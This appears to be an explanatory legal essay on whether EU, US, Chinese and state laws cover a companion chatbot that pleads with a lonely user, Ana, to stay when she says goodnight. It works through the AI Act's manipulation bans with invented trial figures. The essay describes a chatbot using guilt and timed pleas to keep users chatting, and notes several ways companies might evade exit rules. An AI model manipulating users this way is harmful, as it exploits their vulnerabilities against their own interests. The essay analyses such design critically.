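The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans some kinds of manipulation. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The EU has no specific rule on how a companion app must respond when a user says goodbye.

The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission interprets the manipulation ban. They aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. They recommend reading the Act's bans narrowly because the fines are high. The manipulation ban has applied since February 2025. A year later, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, no authority had announced any enforcement of this or the Act's other bans.

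### The elements of the ban

Article 5(1)(a) applies to anyone who sells an AI system, puts it into service or uses it professionally, if five conditions hold:

1. The system deploys a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
2. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
3. It does this by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
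4. They therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
5. This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The plea to Ana could be purposefully manipulative, although it doesn't deceive her and isn't subliminal, since she reads it. The Commission applies that term to techniques that are designed or objectively aim to influence behaviour in a way that undermines autonomy, typically by exploiting biases or psychological vulnerabilities. The company kept the line about loneliness because it made more people stay, which roughly fits that description.

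The ban can apply even if no one intended the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". The Commission interprets it as covering systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data or from training on human feedback, so a company can't avoid the ban by not checking what its model writes. The company does have a defence if the manipulation is incidental and it has taken appropriate steps against any significant harm that is reasonably likely.

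The second condition requires a substantial influence. The Commission borrows its test from EU consumer law, where the standard is how a practice would affect an average consumer who is reasonably well informed and observant. The test isn't statistical, so an authority doesn't have to show that some percentage of people gave in. The company therefore couldn't rule out a substantial influence just by showing that 86% of users in the invented trial of three replies to "goodnight" left despite the plea. If the system tailors its influence to one person, the authority may also consider the effect on that person. The timed plea, which the app saves for Ana's loneliest evenings, would be a good candidate for this.

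### Informed decisions and weakness of will

The third condition is the hardest to apply to Ana. According to the Commission, an informed decision requires knowledge of the options, their risks and benefits, and the system's possible effects on one's behaviour. Ana knows that she can leave, that her alarm is set for seven, and roughly how the plea works on her. She has already made an informed decision to go to bed, and the plea stops her from keeping to it. Read literally, the ban therefore does not cover the version of the story in which she stays while thinking she should go.

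A lawyer for Ana could reply with *Recital 29*, which explains the purpose of the ban and covers techniques that people are aware of but "are not able to control or resist". The European Commission's guidelines also describe the impairment as a reduced ability to make informed *and autonomous* decisions, and the lawyer could argue that a decision isn't fully autonomous if a product can so easily undo it.

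This argument has some force, but the recital's words describe compulsion better than weakness of will. Ana could have closed the app with one tap, and nothing suggests she was unable to. A court might read "not able to resist" loosely, as people do when they say they couldn't resist a second slice of cake, but the Commission's preference for a narrow reading makes that less likely.

The ban fits other versions of the story better. If the plea persuades Ana for ten minutes that sleep hardly matters, it has distorted her view of the risks and benefits. If the app chooses which evening to make its plea and Ana doesn't know this, she lacks information about how the system affects her.

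The fourth condition is easier to establish for a group than for one person. In the invented trial, 14% of users were still typing after the line about loneliness and 5% after "Sleep well". If the line about loneliness drove away nobody who would otherwise have stayed, about 64% of those who stayed after it (9 of every 14) did so because of it. The company's own test results would be the best evidence against the company. The Commission reads this condition as covering behaviour as well as decisions, so it could be met even if Ana never decided to stay and simply went on typing.

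### Whether small losses add up to significant harm

Losing forty minutes of sleep on one night isn't significant harm by ordinary standards. The Commission puts bruises and temporary discomfort below the threshold for significant harm. But it also considers cumulative effects, and treats short-term, reversible effects as less significant "unless they occur frequently". Recital 29 also includes harms that build up over time.

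Suppose the plea works on Ana three nights a week. Over a year she loses 104 hours of sleep, or thirteen full nights. She might have stayed up some of those nights anyway. If the trial's 64% applied to her, the plea would account for about 67 of those hours. Whether that is significant probably depends on how the lost sleep affects her health and work. The Commission mentions insomnia among the problems addictive design can lead to, so the claim wouldn't be absurd.

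Adding up losses across people is less promising. If the plea kept an extra 90,000 users up for forty minutes each, together they would lose 60,000 hours in one night. The Commission treats the number of people affected as relevant, but it also insists that the effects on individuals be material in each case. A company may therefore face less legal risk for causing small losses to many people than for causing large losses to a few.

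Two of the Commission's examples concern companion apps. The first, which illustrates significant psychological harm, uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, encourages addiction-like behaviour and may contribute to suicidal behaviour. The second falls outside the ban because it uses affective computing to be more appealing and holds people's attention, but doesn't otherwise manipulate them in ways likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment. Ana's app is somewhere between the two on the first evening, but may be closer to the harmful example two years later, when she has lost interest in her friends and her work.

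A regulator could easily miss this kind of change, because an inspector who read one evening's conversation with Ana's app would find only a slightly clingy goodbye. In *Interactive AI and Human Behavior*, Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025) draw on a workshop with 13 researchers, regulators and others to argue that the risks of relationship-like AI typically emerge gradually, whereas the usual risk assessments examine a system before release or at fixed intervals.

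The harm condition also protects products like the coach that helps Joe stop smoking. The Commission concludes that a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit isn't likely to cause significant harm, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. A rule that required consent would be stricter, since Joe could fairly object to hidden messages even if they worked.

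### Age, disability and poverty

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. It too requires material distortion of behaviour and actual or likely significant harm, but it has no condition about informed decisions. According to the Commission, this is because these vulnerabilities already reduce people's capacity to make such decisions.

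This brings the law much closer to addressing weakness of will. One of the Commission's examples is a game that studies how individual children play and gives them unpredictable rewards so that they keep playing. The Commission lists children's "lack of self-control" among the vulnerabilities the game exploits, and health problems from lack of sleep among the possible results. If Ana were fourteen, nobody would have to show that the plea left her badly informed. The harm would still have to be significant, though the Commission regards some risks as acceptable for adults but not for children.

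The Commission doesn't count loneliness as a vulnerability here because anybody can be lonely, so it isn't a specific social or economic situation like extreme poverty or being a refugee. The timed plea to an adult can therefore violate only the general ban in Article 5(1)(a), with its awkward condition about informed decisions.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left both provisions unchanged. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added two bans to Article 5. One covers systems that make realistic intimate images or recordings of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. The bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados.

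### Reading emotions and provoking them

Article 5(1)(f) separately bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre may not use voice analysis to detect anger in its employees, but this ban doesn't stop it from using it on customers. Picard's computer piano teacher, which would watch a pupil's face for frustration, would be illegal if a music school required students to use it. A family could probably use it at home, since the Commission allows a language-learning app with emotion recognition outside educational institutions.

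The Commission limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices, gestures and typing rhythm. The ban doesn't cover software that infers sadness from the words a person writes, or software that notes that someone is smiling without concluding that the person is happy. Fatigue counts as a physical state, not an emotion, so it doesn't cover systems that warn tired drivers either.

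Emotion recognition elsewhere is legal but "high-risk", so providers must meet requirements such as risk management and human oversight. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July amendments postponed these requirements for many systems to 2027 and 2028.

These rules do little for Ana. The word "goodnight" is enough to trigger her app's plea, and the app provokes guilt without classifying anything she feels. Even the timed plea falls outside the rules if the app predicts her loneliness from the text of her messages. If it used her typing rhythm instead, it would be an emotion recognition system. A company might try to avoid that classification by predicting only whether she will stay. That might not work, because the Act's definition also covers inferring people's *intentions* from biometric data, and a prediction that she is about to leave seems to do that.

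These rules seem better suited to protecting privacy and guarding against inaccurate software than to preventing manipulation. Recital 44 of the Act, which the Commission quotes, justifies them partly by doubts about whether such systems can identify emotions reliably. But a system can provoke emotions by trial and error without identifying them.

The Act also requires companion apps to tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. That duty has applied since August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The Commission adds that a system that complies may still break the bans in Article 5. Ana already knew that she was chatting with software. Tom gets no such notice from his feed, because the Commission doesn't regard a recommender system as interacting with people directly.

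Other European laws may fill some of the gaps. EU consumer law prohibits misleading and aggressive commercial practices without requiring significant harm, as noted in the guidelines on Article 5. It could suit Ana's case better than the AI Act does, if staying in a conversation counts as the kind of consumer decision it protects. The Digital Services Act, which is more relevant to Tom's case, bars online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users.

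### Companion chatbots in New York, California and China

Some governments have written rules for companion chatbots. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to remind users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours in a long one, that they aren't talking to a human. Operators must also have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

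California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think it is, and to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also suggest a break at least every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of $1,000 per violation or their actual losses.

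Neither law, as enacted, covers the plea to Ana. She stayed for only forty minutes, so she would never have seen a reminder that appears every three hours, and she already knew the information in it. An earlier version of the California bill came closer by requiring operators to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from encouraging more engagement, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

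In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures that require providers of emotional companionship services to offer a convenient way to leave and not to obstruct users who want to do so. If a user asks to leave by pressing a button or typing a keyword, the service must stop promptly. The draft also requires a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use, and it forbids providers from making addiction or the replacement of social contact a design goal.

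Under that wording, the company behind Ana's chatbot would have to treat "goodnight" as a request to leave, and could hardly answer with a plea to stay. The exit rule avoids the difficulties in the EU's ban because nobody has to establish whether Ana was informed, whether she could have resisted, or how much harm she suffered. A company could still try to evade it by arguing that "goodnight" isn't a keyword, or by having its chatbot bring up something fascinating at five to eleven, before she has mentioned leaving. The draft also aims to do much more than protect users from pleas, including controlling political content, but a country could copy the exit rule without the rest.

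### Consumer protection in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on manipulative AI, but the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers and how they make money from engagement. The orders were part of a study and didn't accuse any company of breaking the law.

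Ana's app doesn't deceive her, so her case would fit better under the ban on unfair practices. Federal law treats a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Ana would have a stronger claim of substantial injury than in Europe, because the Federal Trade Commission has long held that a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial. Avoidability is again a problem, because she could have closed the app. A court would have to decide whether it is reasonable to expect that of her when the company has tested which words are most likely to stop her.

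### What people in Britain objected to

Britain has no law that explicitly addresses emotion recognition. For *On manipulation by emotional AI*, written while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, researchers at four British universities studied what adults in Britain think of the technology. They first held ten focus groups with 46 people, using fictional scenarios set in everyday places such as homes, cars and workplaces to make the abstract subject easier to discuss.

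Participants raised manipulation mainly in relation to "emotoys" (toys that respond to a child's face and speech) and social media that profiles people's emotions. They connected such social media with deepfakes, false information and conspiracy theories, and feared that it damages people's ability to think and act rationally. They objected that both technologies covertly exploit people's weaknesses.

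The researchers then surveyed a representative sample of 2,068 adults about ten uses of emotional AI, two of which concerned manipulation. They included both positive and negative statements to avoid prompting worry. Large majorities were still concerned about manipulation through social media and the toys.

These objections match the EU's bans fairly well. The concern about covert influence resembles Article 5(1)(a), and the concern about toys resembles Article 5(1)(b), where the Commission's examples include a toy that dares children to do dangerous things. But the survey's two manipulation scenarios came from issues the focus groups had raised, so the results don't show whether people would object as much to an open plea from a companion app. The survey also measures worry, which gives legislators a reason to look into a practice but isn't evidence that the practice does harm.

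### The case for a general right

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in his 2025 book that people have a moral right not to be manipulated, and he seriously considers making it a legal right. A general right would have an advantage over a list of banned practices because companies can invent new techniques faster than legislators can ban them. If a law prohibited pleas about loneliness, Ana's company could have its AI hint that it has one more thing to say.

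Sunstein also compares some manipulation to theft, which is a good argument that the harm is not too slight for the law. He writes that people who lie or deceive often try to take something without consent, such as money or time. A company that sells advertisements or subscriptions profits from the forty minutes that Ana loses. If it had used a similar trick to take five pounds from her, few people would say that she should have had more willpower.

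The main objection to a general right against manipulation is that the concept is too vague to enforce. Philosophers disagree about whether an open plea is manipulation, and Sunstein himself doubts that a single definition can cover every case. One of his test cases is a father who urges his adult child to visit by mentioning the years he spent raising them and how little time he may have left. This may well be manipulation, but hardly anyone would want a court to hear the case. Another is a government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets. A general right might therefore also stop the state from doing things that save lives.

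The EU's experience supports the objection to some extent. *On manipulation by emotional AI* cites criticism that the draft Act was vague about how AI manipulates people, and the Future of Privacy Forum finds a high threshold and "some highly subjective elements" in the final bans. Defenders of a general right can answer that courts already work with words like "unfair" and "reasonable" and clarify them case by case. That is true, but the company in the first case risks a fine of 7% of its turnover before the meaning is clear.

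Sunstein proposes beginning with particular practices, such as a hotel advertising a room at $200 a night and then adding $90 in fees. A legislature can require hotels to advertise the full price without having to define manipulation, and an inspector can check whether they comply. A rule about how companion apps respond to goodbyes could work similarly, and could follow the model of the EU's new ban on non-consensual intimate images. That ban covers makers of general-purpose systems only if the forbidden output is foreseeable and reproducible and they lack reasonable safeguards against it. An inspector could say goodbye to a companion app 200 times, as De Freitas and colleagues did, and count how often it tries to make the user stay.
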